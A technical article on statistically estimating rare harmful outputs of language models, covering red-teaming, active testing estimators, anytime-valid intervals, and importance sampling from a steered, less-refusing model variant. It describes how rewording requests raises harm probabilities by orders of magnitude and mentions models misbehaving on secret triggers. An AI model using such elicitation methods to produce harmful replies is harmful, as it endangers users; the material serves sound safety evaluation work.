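ABS finds more revenue than random auditing but estimates the total less precisely. The paper gives the variance in the second setting as 1.7 times that of an all-random sample, but this is the ratio of the standard deviations. The variance is 2.8 times as large, so the 600 audits estimate the total about as precisely as 216 random ones.

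It also had an advantage over the strategy that estimated the total from random picks alone, because it made 120 random audits a year instead of about 60. When the team raised the random share to 20%, that strategy's spread fell to 29.9% and its revenue to $38.7 million, but the second ABS setting was still better on both measures. Part of the remaining gap may arise because ABS counts the high-prediction returns at their known value, while the other strategy's estimate leaves out its targeted audits. An estimate based on a separate random sample could also count targeted audits at their known value, provided those audits were equally thorough.

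The team also tried Thompson sampling, a common method that selects items by drawing random values based on the model's predictions and their uncertainty. They tested it on census data, using people's incomes in place of unpaid tax. To estimate the inclusion probabilities, they simulated the selection 1,000 times and counted how often it chose each person. About 75% of the estimates were zero, so weighting could not work. Randomness in the selection is therefore not enough if nobody can calculate the resulting probabilities.

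### Red-teaming finds examples but gives no rate

Red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is like a targeted audit. Suppose one team gets harmful answers in 40 of 1,000 attempts, and a more skilled team gets them in 400 of 1,000 from the same model. The difference comes from the attackers' skill, and neither figure estimates how often ordinary users receive a harmful answer. A team that finds nothing in 1,000 attempts can't apply the rule of three to ordinary use, because its attempts are not a random sample of that use.

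Such results are still valuable as discoveries, because they give developers material for repairing the model, training a classifier or testing a judge's recall.

A team searching real traffic faces a similar conflict. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a platform whose moderators must both remove the worst posts and measure how common violations are. In our running example, the top 1% of interactions by risk score contains 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The table shows how many harmful interactions the company would find with 10,000 labels, and the standard error of its estimate as a share of the true rate.

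| Labels in the top 1% | Harmful interactions found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform) | 1 | 100% |
| 17% | 14 | 53% |
| 50% | 40 | 64% |
| 90% | 72 | 141% |
| 100% | 80 | No estimate for the rest |

Moving from a uniform sample to the 17% split finds more cases and also estimates the total more accurately. Moving from there to an even split triples the number of cases found and raises the error only from 53% to 64%. Beyond an even split, finding more cases raises the error much more sharply.

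ABS would need some adjustment here. It samples bands according to their average score and ignores their size, so with these two bands it would give the low one at most half of the labels unless the analyst set a higher minimum. The allocation that gives the most precise estimate puts 83% of the labels in the low band.

### One sample or two

The argument for a combined sample is that each audit can both find unpaid tax and help estimate the total. In the tax experiment, ABS found more than three times as much money as random audits and audited fewer honest taxpayers. The targeted audits also improved the model. When the team trained it on random picks alone, it found $1.3 million to $6.2 million less. According to GAO, the IRS is exploring ways to combine operational and random audits in its estimates. It has a practical reason to, because its random sample now includes fewer than 500 claims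 for a tax credit for low earners, down from more than 2,500.

Finding cases while estimating the total would probably be harder nationally than in the experiment. The 480 returns chosen with certainty were about 4% of the test population. The 2,500 returns that the IRS now selects for their high expected tax change are about 0.002% of all individual returns, so if they were also given a weight of 1 in the estimate, they would barely affect the total.

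A separate random sample is easier to check than ABS. An outsider needs only the size of each band and the number of audits in it, while ABS also requires the exact model, transformation and bands used that year. Such records can easily be incomplete. In 2024, GAO found that no set of IRS documents contained everything an analyst would need to run the models behind the agency's new research sample. The IRS has since documented how to run them, but GAO reports that work on a process for validating them was on hold in May 2025 and that the plan for evaluating the new sampling method was still incomplete.

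A sample that no model has influenced also protects better against new evasion schemes. A model trained on past audits may give a new scheme a low score. ABS would still include such cases occasionally, but with such a large weight that one case could dominate the year's estimate. An independent sample lets the IRS compare an old and a new model fairly, which Stripe could not do using only the payments its first fraud model had allowed.

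For taxes, the separate sample seems better. About half of random audits find something, so even 1,500 produce hundreds of informative cases. If a behaviour occurs only once in ten thousand cases, 1,500 random labels would usually include no examples of it, so an AI company has to use its risk score. But it can still freeze the classifier and the bands before drawing the sample, choose the allocation purely for the estimate, and give the red team a separate budget.

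The red team's discoveries in the log can still improve the estimate. The company counts each one once and estimates only the number of harmful interactions that the team did not find. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the team's search doesn't depend on which interactions are in the random sample. With the 17% split, finding all 80 high-scoring cases would reduce the standard error from 53% of the true rate to 49%. Finding ten of the 20 low-scoring cases would reduce it to 41%, so the team would help most by searching among interactions that the classifier scores low.

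## Bias from choosing what to label next: active testing

In the designs so far, the team decides how to sample before anyone labels the sample. A team could instead pick items one at a time, using each label to help choose the next item. *Active learning* does this to train models. People label the items the model is least sure about, and the model is then trained on those labels. This takes fewer labels, but it also fills the labelled set with hard and unusual cases, so the share of failures in it is usually higher than in the population. *Active testing* picks test items in a similar way and then corrects the estimate for this bias.

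Most work on active learning ignores the bias. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, checked the 15 most-cited papers that cite a well-known study of the method. Two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. Ignoring the bias can be harmless in training. When Farquhar and colleagues removed it, their neural networks performed slightly worse, apparently because the bias had been offsetting some of their overfitting. An evaluation has no overfitting to offset, so the bias only adds error.

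### Five items and two labels

Suppose a log has five items, of which A and B are harmful and C, D and E are not. The true rate of harm is 40%, and the company can label only two items. A model gives A a high suspicion score, so the first draw has a 50% chance of picking A and a 12.5% chance of picking each of the others. Because A and B look alike, if the first draw picks one of them and it is labelled harmful, the second draw has a 70% chance of picking the other and a 10% chance of picking each remaining item. If the first item is labelled harmless, each of the four remaining items has a 25% chance.

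The plain average of the two labels has a mean of 62.5% over repeated samples, partly because A is selected far more often than C. Earlier we corrected for unequal selection by dividing by the inclusion probability, but here the company can't calculate one. Suppose it draws C and then B. B's overall chance of entering the sample depends on what the company would have done after drawing A, and therefore on A's label, which it never collected.

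The chance of each draw is known when the draw is made. Dividing by that chance alone is still not enough, because the second draw can't pick the first item again and so represents only four of the five items. In the example, the estimate calculated this way averages about 34%.

Weighting cannot correct for an item that has no chance of being selected. If E were harmful too and the rule never picked it, the true rate would be 60%, but a correctly weighted estimate would average 40%. Always labelling the highest-scoring item is an extreme case of this problem, because every other item has no chance of selection at that step. As an easy fix, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking an item uniformly at random some of the time and following the rule otherwise.

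### The plain and the levelled estimator

Their correction starts from the fact that, at any point, the company already knows part of the answer. Let N be the size of the log, M the number of labels, yₘ the m-th label (1 if harmful) and qₘ the chance with which draw m picked its item, given everything known by then. After m − 1 labels, the harmful items found so far contribute their exact share of the total. One more draw estimates the rest:

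aₘ = (y₁ + … + yₘ₋₁) / N + yₘ / (N × qₘ).

Averaged over the possible choices at draw m, the last term equals the number of harmful items still unlabelled, divided by N. Adding the known part gives the true rate. This holds whatever the earlier labels were and however they changed the rule, as long as every unlabelled item has some chance. Each aₘ is therefore unbiased, and so is their average, which Farquhar and colleagues call the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. Collecting the terms for each label gives a weighted average of the labels, in which label m has the weight

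1 / (N × qₘ) + (M − m) / N.

Even when all the draws are uniform, PURE gives early labels more weight than later ones, because an early label also appears in the known part of every later estimate. With five items and two uniform draws, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8. The unequal weights add noise without any benefit.

The levelled estimator, LURE, removes it by averaging the aₘ unequally. It multiplies each one by

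cₘ = N(N − M) / ( (N − m)(N − m + 1) ),

which grows with m, so later estimates, which leave less to guess, count for more. The cₘ add up to M and don't depend on the labels, so the result is still unbiased. The weight on label m becomes

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1 ).

This weight averages 1 at every position. It is exactly 1 when the draws are uniform or when the company labels the whole log. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE has lower variance than PURE under a mild condition on the selection rule.

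If the company draws A and then B, LURE gives A a weight of 0.55 and B a weight of 0.36, and their average is 45%. The table gives every possible result.

| Draws | Probability | Plain average | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 35% | 100% | 44% | 45% |
| A, then a harmless item | 15% | 50% | 30% | 28% |
| B, then A | 8.75% | 100% | 104% | 90% |
| B, then a harmless item | 3.75% | 50% | 90% | 73% |
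| A harmless item, then A or B | 18.75% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Two harmless items | 18.75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average result | | 62.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Standard error (points) | | 37.5 | 27.9 | 24.8 |

Two uniform draws would have a standard error of 30 points, so LURE is somewhat more precise as well as unbiased. Its advantage over PURE disappears when the sample is a small part of the log. With 10,000 labels from a million interactions, every cₘ lies between 0.99 and 1.01.

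### The surrogate model

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) turned the correction into a method for evaluating models. The method estimates the tested model's average loss, where the loss on each item measures how wrong the model's answer is. If the chance of drawing an item were exactly proportional to its loss, a single draw would give the average exactly. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues train a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict the correct label. They then draw each item with probability proportional to the loss the surrogate predicts for it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the predicted loss is the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the tested model made a mistake.

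This rule differs from the usual ones for active learning. Labelling an item whose label is nearly random does little to improve a model, because more data won't make such items predictable, but an evaluator has to include them because the tested model will often get them wrong. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this on pictures of clothing, where choosing items by a popular active learning rule gave a less accurate estimate of the loss than choosing them by a simple measure of the model's total uncertainty.

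The surrogate's predictions also have to be able to differ from the tested model's. In one experiment, the tested model was an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. Using the classifier's own uncertainty to choose test items gave worse estimates than uniform sampling. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, worked best as the surrogate, apparently because it made different mistakes.

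The larger tests used classifiers trained on 50,000 images, with groups of 5 to 10 similar networks as surrogates. Each of the 1,000 runs drew labels from 1,000 test images. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories), and about half as many on CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred categories).

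These savings are based on the median squared error, which is a poor guide for rare harms. If an estimate is slightly too low in 99 runs and a hundred times too high in the last, the last run barely affects the median. An appendix repeats the comparison using the mean log squared error, but taking the logarithm also reduces the influence of the largest errors.

The acquisition rule also needs to change for rare harms. If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, sampling in proportion to the expected loss means sampling in proportion to risk. In our running example, that was no better than uniform sampling, and sampling in proportion to the square root of the risk was best. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which equals the square root of the risk when the loss is always 0 or 1.

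### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) showed that active testing can work with a surrogate that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated. The paper evaluated the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech. Active testing lowered the estimation error by a median of 32% across label counts of up to 400. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for evaluating the 70-billion-parameter model.

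Active testing failed in one case, when the large model was both surrogate and target on a set of film reviews, because some of the reviews had wrong labels. A strong surrogate is confident about an easy review, so that review is unlikely to be selected. If it is selected and its label is wrong, the tested model appears to have made a serious mistake, and the review's large weight magnifies it. Berrada and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses. Of these, 67% had wrong labels, but about 45 reviews had correct ones. The AI company couldn't use this filter because it would also remove real harm that the surrogate had missed.

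LURE has worked less well on longer answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of it on four question-answering benchmarks where models write out their answers, and neither beat uniform sampling. They attribute this to the individual weights, which become very large when the surrogate is sure of an answer that the tested model gets wrong.

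Their alternative again sorts questions into bands. A small model answers each question ten times, and the method assigns the questions to five bands by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then divides the labels among the bands using an approximate version of Neyman's rule. This matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, for instance 266 instead of 340 on one benchmark. The saving is modest, but no single question can dominate the result.

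A parallel line of research in statistics uses the model's predictions in the estimate as well as in the choice of items. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, label mostly the items a model is unsure about and rely on its predictions for the rest. If fᵢ is the prediction for item i, πᵢ its chance of selection and Dᵢ is 1 if someone labels it, the estimate is the average over the log of

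fᵢ + Dᵢ × (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ.

This is prediction-powered inference with unequal chances of selection. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) added earlier models' results on the same questions and matched the precision of uniform sampling with as few as one-fifth as many questions.

Later results from the same group are more mixed. Wu and colleagues compared several methods on eight datasets. Their own method, which chooses the next item from everything still unlabelled, was more precise than uniform sampling on five of the seven datasets where the intervals were reliable, and clearly less precise on the other two. On three datasets, updating the model after every label made its predictions worse, and leaving it unchanged improved the estimates. The eighth dataset is the relevant one here because it is the only one with a really rare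 outcome.

### One confident mistake at one in ten thousand

The eighth dataset was the credit-card data mentioned earlier. Nominal 95% intervals from a uniform sample of 2.5% of the payments contained the true rate about 92% of the time. When a model guided the selection, they contained it 64.6% of the time with Wu and colleagues' method, 63.4% with prediction-powered active testing and 82.0% with a version of Zrnic and Candès's method.

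The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples containing none of these 39 produced estimates that were too low and standard errors that were too small. This seems likely, because the company's two-band sample had the same problem. All three methods already made half of their draws uniformly, but at this budget those draws would include, on average, only about 0.5 of the 39 frauds.

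Suppose the surrogate in our running example is so confident about the low band that it gives those 990,000 interactions, 20 of them harmful, only 100 of the 10,000 labels. Each of those labels then counts for 9,900 interactions. In 998 runs out of 1,000, the company finds none of the 20 harmful interactions and reports a total of about 80, with a standard error of about 1. In the other two, it finds one and reports nearly 10,000. The reports average 100, the true total, as the theory predicts, but each is far less accurate than it appears.

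Learning from labels doesn't help much here, because new labels can correct the surrogate only after someone finds an overlooked case, and that happens in almost no runs.

The usual fix is to set a minimum chance of selection for each item. Kossen and colleagues never let it fall below a fifth of what it would be under uniform sampling. Mixing in uniform draws, as in defensive importance sampling, has a similar effect. The table shows how different mixtures would perform for the company, with the standard error given as a share of the true rate.

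| Uniform draws | Labels in the low band | Chance of finding an overlooked case | Error if the top band holds 80 cases | Error if it holds 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.2% | 445% | 100% |
| 20% | 2,060 | 4% | 99% | 25% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10% | 64% | 20% |
| 80% | 7,940 | 15% | 54% | 25% |
| All | 9,900 | 18% | 100% | 100% |

The third column assumes 20 overlooked cases. A floor like Kossen and colleagues' would only bring the company back to about the precision of uniform sampling. The best mixture is mostly uniform, and even that misses all the overlooked cases 85% of the time.

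Mixing in uniform draws leaves fewer labels for suspicious interactions. With 80% uniform draws, the company would find about 16 of the 80 high-scoring cases, compared with 79 if the surrogate guided every draw. The extra error in the estimate is small even when the surrogate is excellent (last column). Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the variance that is inversely proportional to the floor. For a rare behaviour, making at least half of the draws uniform guarantees a variance no more than about twice that of a uniform sample, however bad the surrogate is.

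In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose how to mix the model's sampling probabilities with uniform ones. They label an initial batch, use it to estimate where the model makes mistakes, and then pick a point on a path between the two sets of probabilities. Their preferred path multiplies powers of the two, so at the halfway point each item's probability is proportional to the square root of its original one. This would be the best allocation if the original probabilities were proportional to the true risk.

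In tests on survey data and on texts labelled by GPT-4o, the method was almost never worse than uniform sampling, while choosing what to label by the model's stated confidence was often worse. But an initial batch of 1,000 random interactions from our log would usually contain no harmful ones, so the company could not use it to estimate the surrogate's mistakes.

Using a surrogate from a different family than the tested model is also worth the extra work. Berrada and colleagues found that Gemma 3, a small Google model, was particularly good at choosing questions for testing Llama on a harder benchmark. Still, two models trained on much the same text may both classify a new kind of dangerous answer as harmless. A surrogate from a different family makes such a shared blind spot less likely, but only the uniform draws give some protection if it exists.

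### Stopping when the number looks good

Choosing items one at a time makes it tempting to stop early. Suppose the company samples uniformly and plans to collect 10,000 labels, but looks at the results after 5,000. If it has found no harmful interactions, it stops and reports zero. Otherwise it continues to 10,000. It will stop early 61% of the time, and its estimates will average 70 per million instead of the true 100. If it instead stopped early only when it had found something, its estimates would average 130.

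LURE doesn't correct this, because the proof that it is unbiased assumes that the number of labels doesn't depend on their values. Ordinary confidence intervals rely on the same assumption. Whatever the true rate is, a team that starts again after every harmful case will eventually get 30,000 clean labels in a row, and could then use the rule of three to claim a rate below one in ten thousand.

*Anytime-valid* intervals allow for this. A 95% *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every label, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The company can then check the interval as often as it likes and stop labelling at any point. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, according to *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a study of how to check datasets for wrong labels.

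One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler for each possible rate, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does for experiments on the inner workings of neural networks. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets against their assigned rate, say 5 in 10,000, at odds that would be fair if that rate were correct. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game is at most one in twenty. The interval therefore excludes every rate whose gambler has ever reached $20.

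Suppose the gamblers bet that the true rate is lower than claimed, and stake everything on each interaction being harmless. After n clean labels, the gambler for rate p has 1/(1 − p)ⁿ dollars, which reaches $20 when p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, so the team can safely use that rule at any time as long as it counts from the first label. But a single harmful interaction bankrupts all the gamblers, and the limit never improves again.

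A bettor who stakes only half their money each time still has money left after a harmful case. The upper limit after 10,000 clean labels is then 6 in 10,000, instead of the 3 in 10,000 from staking everything. After one harmful case it is 7.4 in 10,000, compared with 4.7 for an ordinary one-sided limit. In exchange for the wider limit, evaluators can stop labelling at any time.

Unequal weights make the limit much looser. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* divides each weighted label by the largest weight it could have had, places the bets, and multiplies the resulting limit by that largest weight. With the all-or-nothing bet, a sample of 10,000 with no failures then gives a limit of 3 in 10,000 times the largest weight, where a uniform draw has a weight of 1. If half the draws are uniform, the largest weight is about 2 and the limit is about 6 in 10,000. Without any uniform draws, a surprise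 in our example has a weight of 99, and the limit is about 3%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) has the same problem with human audits of automatic scores, because part of the interval's width is inversely proportional to the smallest audit probability.

Researchers are working on selection rules that keep these intervals narrow. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) constructs them for weighted samples, and *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* reports that its method usually needed far fewer audits than other anytime-valid methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) designs the questions to shrink the interval for a model's accuracy, but also cites an argument that uniform sampling may do about as well. For the company, fixing the number of labels in advance is simpler and gives a tighter limit. If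 it needs to stop early, it should report the anytime-valid interval and not rely on the estimate, which still averages 70 in the example above.

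## Importance sampling of a language model's own outputs

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random. It can therefore refuse the same request thousands of times and then answer it harmfully. An analyst who can run the model can estimate a request's *harm probability*, the chance that any one reply to it is harmful. This takes many replies when the harm is rare, but importance sampling can reduce the number. The principle is the same as for Pinterest's logged items, except that the analyst generates the replies instead of drawing them from a log.

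### From one request to a deployment rate

The expected rate of harm in deployment is the average probability of a harmful reply over all the requests that users send. Models with the same expected rate can need different repairs. If 100 requests in a million always draw a harmful reply and the others never do, the company can look for those 100 and fix the model's responses to them. If every request has a one in ten thousand chance of drawing a harmful reply, the expected rate is the same, but there are no especially risky requests to look for.

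Suppose the traffic of the company in our example lies somewhere in between.

| Kind of request | Number | Harm probability | Expected harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Borderline | 9,000 | 1 in 300 | 30 |
| Openly harmful | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |

The company draws m requests at random and generates k replies to each. If r is a request's harm probability, the variance of the estimated rate is

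Var(r) / m + Average[ r(1 − r) ] / (m × k).

The error in an estimated rate comes partly from differences between requests and partly from chance in the replies. With 10,000 labels, sampling one reply to each of 10,000 requests gives a standard error of 100% of the true rate. Sampling a hundred replies to each of 100 requests gives 216%, because a sample of 100 requests usually contains no openly harmful requests. To estimate an overall rate, it is therefore better to try new requests than to sample more replies to the same ones.

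If the company knew the exact harm probability of each of 10,000 random requests, the second term would disappear and the error would fall to 19%. But at 500 labelled replies per request, 10,000 labels would cover only 20 requests, and the error would be above 400%. Estimating harm probabilities therefore makes sense mainly when an automated judge does the labelling, or when the requests are important enough to study one by one.

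### The same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour an evaluator can miss by checking only one reply per request. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding jailbreaks. Five models each gave one deterministic reply to each request, made by always picking the likeliest token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled replies. A language model trained as a judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

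| Model | Harmful in one deterministic reply | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

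The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful reply. Olmo's figure suggests the actual error rate is lower. If that rate were the same for all models and requests, it could be at most about 2 in 100,000, and false alarms would explain at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But error rates can differ between models, so a person should check the flags on requests that received only one or two. The models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages don't describe today's leading systems.

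### Sampling from a less cautious variant

Angell and colleagues avoid generating 10,000 replies per request by sampling from a variant of the model that refuses less often. They make the variant by adjusting the original model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. The variant's raw rate of harm is far too high to use as an estimate for the original model, so they weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant.

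Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes reply x to the request, and q(x) the probability that the variant does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. From k replies by the variant, the estimated harm probability is

r̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

This estimator has the same form as the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator and is unbiased as long as the variant has some chance of writing every harmful reply that the original model could. The analyst can calculate the reply's probabilities under the two models, p(x) and q(x), exactly by running the reply through each model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

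Suppose a request has only three possible replies.

| Reply | Harmful | Original model | Variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | 0.9999 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Harmful answer A | Yes | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer B | Yes | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

The true harm probability is 0.0001. If ten samples from the variant contain five refusals, four copies of A and one of B, the estimate is (4 × 0.0002 + 0.0004) / 10 = 0.00012. With 500 samples, the standard error is about 5% of the true probability when sampling from the variant, compared with 447% when sampling from the original model.

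Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this error into two parts. If v is the share of the variant's replies that are harmful, the squared relative error from k samples is

(1 − v + D) / (k × v),

where D measures how unequal the weights are among the harmful replies (their variance divided by their squared mean). In the example v is 0.45 and D is only 0.08. A variant that produces more harm increases v, which helps, but it often also increases D, because it produces harm in ways that the original model would not.

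### Why long replies need extra care

A real reply has hundreds of tokens, so its weight is the product of hundreds of ratios. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies by only about 0.1 from token to token, independently. By Kish's formula, 10,000 harmful replies would be equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted ones if each reply had 100 tokens, about 180 if each had 400, and less than one if each had 1,000.

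The first of Angell and colleagues' two remedies is to draw each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. If the original model's share is α, no token can contribute a ratio above 1/α. This rules out infinite weights, but it is a weak guarantee for a long reply because the limits multiply across tokens. With equal shares, a reply of 100 tokens could in principle have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Choosing one of the two models at random to write the whole reply would cap the weight at 2, but half of the replies would then come from the original model, and nearly all of those would be harmless.

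The other remedy is to let the variant write only the opening and have the original model write the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are identical, so later tokens don't affect the weight. This probably works well for refusals, because a model that has started to comply often continues. It would work less well for a harm that emerges only late in a long answer.

Neither remedy helps much if the variant rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model produces. Suppose the variant writes answer B with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.05, so that B's weight is 0.2. About 95% of the time, 500 samples will contain no B, and the estimate will be about 0.00008, with a reported standard error of about 5%. Otherwise, the estimate will be about 0.00048 or more. The true standard error is about 90%.

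The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem. When only A turns up, all the harmful replies have the same weight, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues warn that harmful replies missing from the sample can make the real inequality of the weights arbitrarily large while the measured inequality stays small.

### How good the estimates are at one in ten thousand

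Angell and colleagues chose the variant's settings on 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and applied them to all the requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested it on flattery and on invented facts, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

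They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in ten thousand. This seems right for the order of magnitude, but their data can't support much more precision. They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies, which at that probability give a standard error of about 100%. They also left out requests for which none of the ordinary replies were harmful. That removes about 37% of requests with a true probability of one in ten thousand, and the measured probability for the rest averages 1.6 in ten thousand. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to test with any practical amount of ordinary sampling.

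Yang and colleagues avoided this by studying events whose probability they could calculate. Most of these events were a particular token appearing anywhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens. Adding up the model's probability for that token at each step gives the event's true probability to within about 1%, even if the token never appears. They trained modified copies of two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to produce the event more often without differing too much from the original. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training.

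This is strong evidence that importance sampling can work for very rare outputs, though its precision is still modest. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the average error at the 95th percentile was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The events were also easy to target, because the model's probability for a token shows at every step whether training is making progress. A dangerous plan spread over a long answer has no such simple signal. Angell and colleagues' method needs some harmful replies to tune the variant, and these may be hard to find when harm is very rare.

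### Rewording, the judge and access to the model

A harm probability applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 313 requests, and it refused for four of them. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings, not attempts to get around the safeguards, but the estimated harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Even if every other wording were safe, the average over the 26 wordings would be 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original estimate.

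The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but ordinary sampling confirmed that wording affects how often a model gives harmful replies. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of 100 requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimate. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. An evaluator who wants a rate for a kind of request should therefore spread the samples over many wordings. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the worst harm probability among unseen requests, which requires further assumptions about the traffic.

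Weighting can make the effect of the judge's errors more erratic. In the three-reply example, a refusal has a weight of 1.8, which is 9,000 times that of answer A. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. A set of 500 samples then has about a 3% chance of including such a false alarm, and a single one adds 0.0036 to an estimate that should be 0.0001. On average, these false alarms double the estimate. A person can prevent this by checking only the few flagged replies with large weights.

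The method also requires access that outsiders seldom have. The analyst needs the model's weights to make the variant, and the probability of every token under both models. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's reply. They tested single-turn requests and models that don't reason before answering. With a reasoning model, the importance weight would have to cover the reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. In a multi-turn conversation, the analyst would also have to simulate the user.

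### Searching over inputs and extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimated the probability that a model would output a particular token when given a random input, a problem they called *low-probability estimation*. They drew inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and had the model always choose its most likely next token. The probability therefore depended only on which inputs were drawn, whereas Angell and colleagues fix the request and study only the replies.

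Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a given target token. The first, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that make the target more likely and uses weights to correct for the search. The second records the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it calculates the next token, on a sample of random inputs, and estimates how often activations would fall in the region that produces the target. Their main version of the second method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n inputs into n² artificial activations, so 65,000 inputs yield more than four billion.

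They tested both on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of input, and target tokens whose probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once. Searching over inputs gave the most accurate estimates, followed by recombining activations. They estimated the true values from about 4.3 billion random inputs, with a standard error of nearly 50% for the rarest tokens.

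The search fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the study originated, gives an example in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. A model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. No feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen code, so the estimate would be zero, whereas treating the output as random would immediately give the right probability. A similar problem might arise with a model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger phrase. ARC also acknowledges that a developer could simply block a single worrying token, and that the behaviours that matter involve long outputs or actions in the world.

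Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search among activations instead of inputs. They fit a probability distribution to recorded activations and draw points from it. Each point is scored by how close the target token is to being the model's most likely output. The method discards points that score below a threshold, copies the others and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that brings the score below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target token is the most likely output. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of points that survived each round. If half survive every time, 30 rounds give an estimate of about one in a billion.

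*Adaptive multilevel splitting* needs the model's weights and a sample of its activations, but it doesn't need an input that triggers the behaviour. The analyst has to trust the distribution fitted to those activations, because splitting may reach activations that no real input produces. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, searching over inputs often estimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens as zero, and recombining activations tended to overestimate them. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more between tokens.

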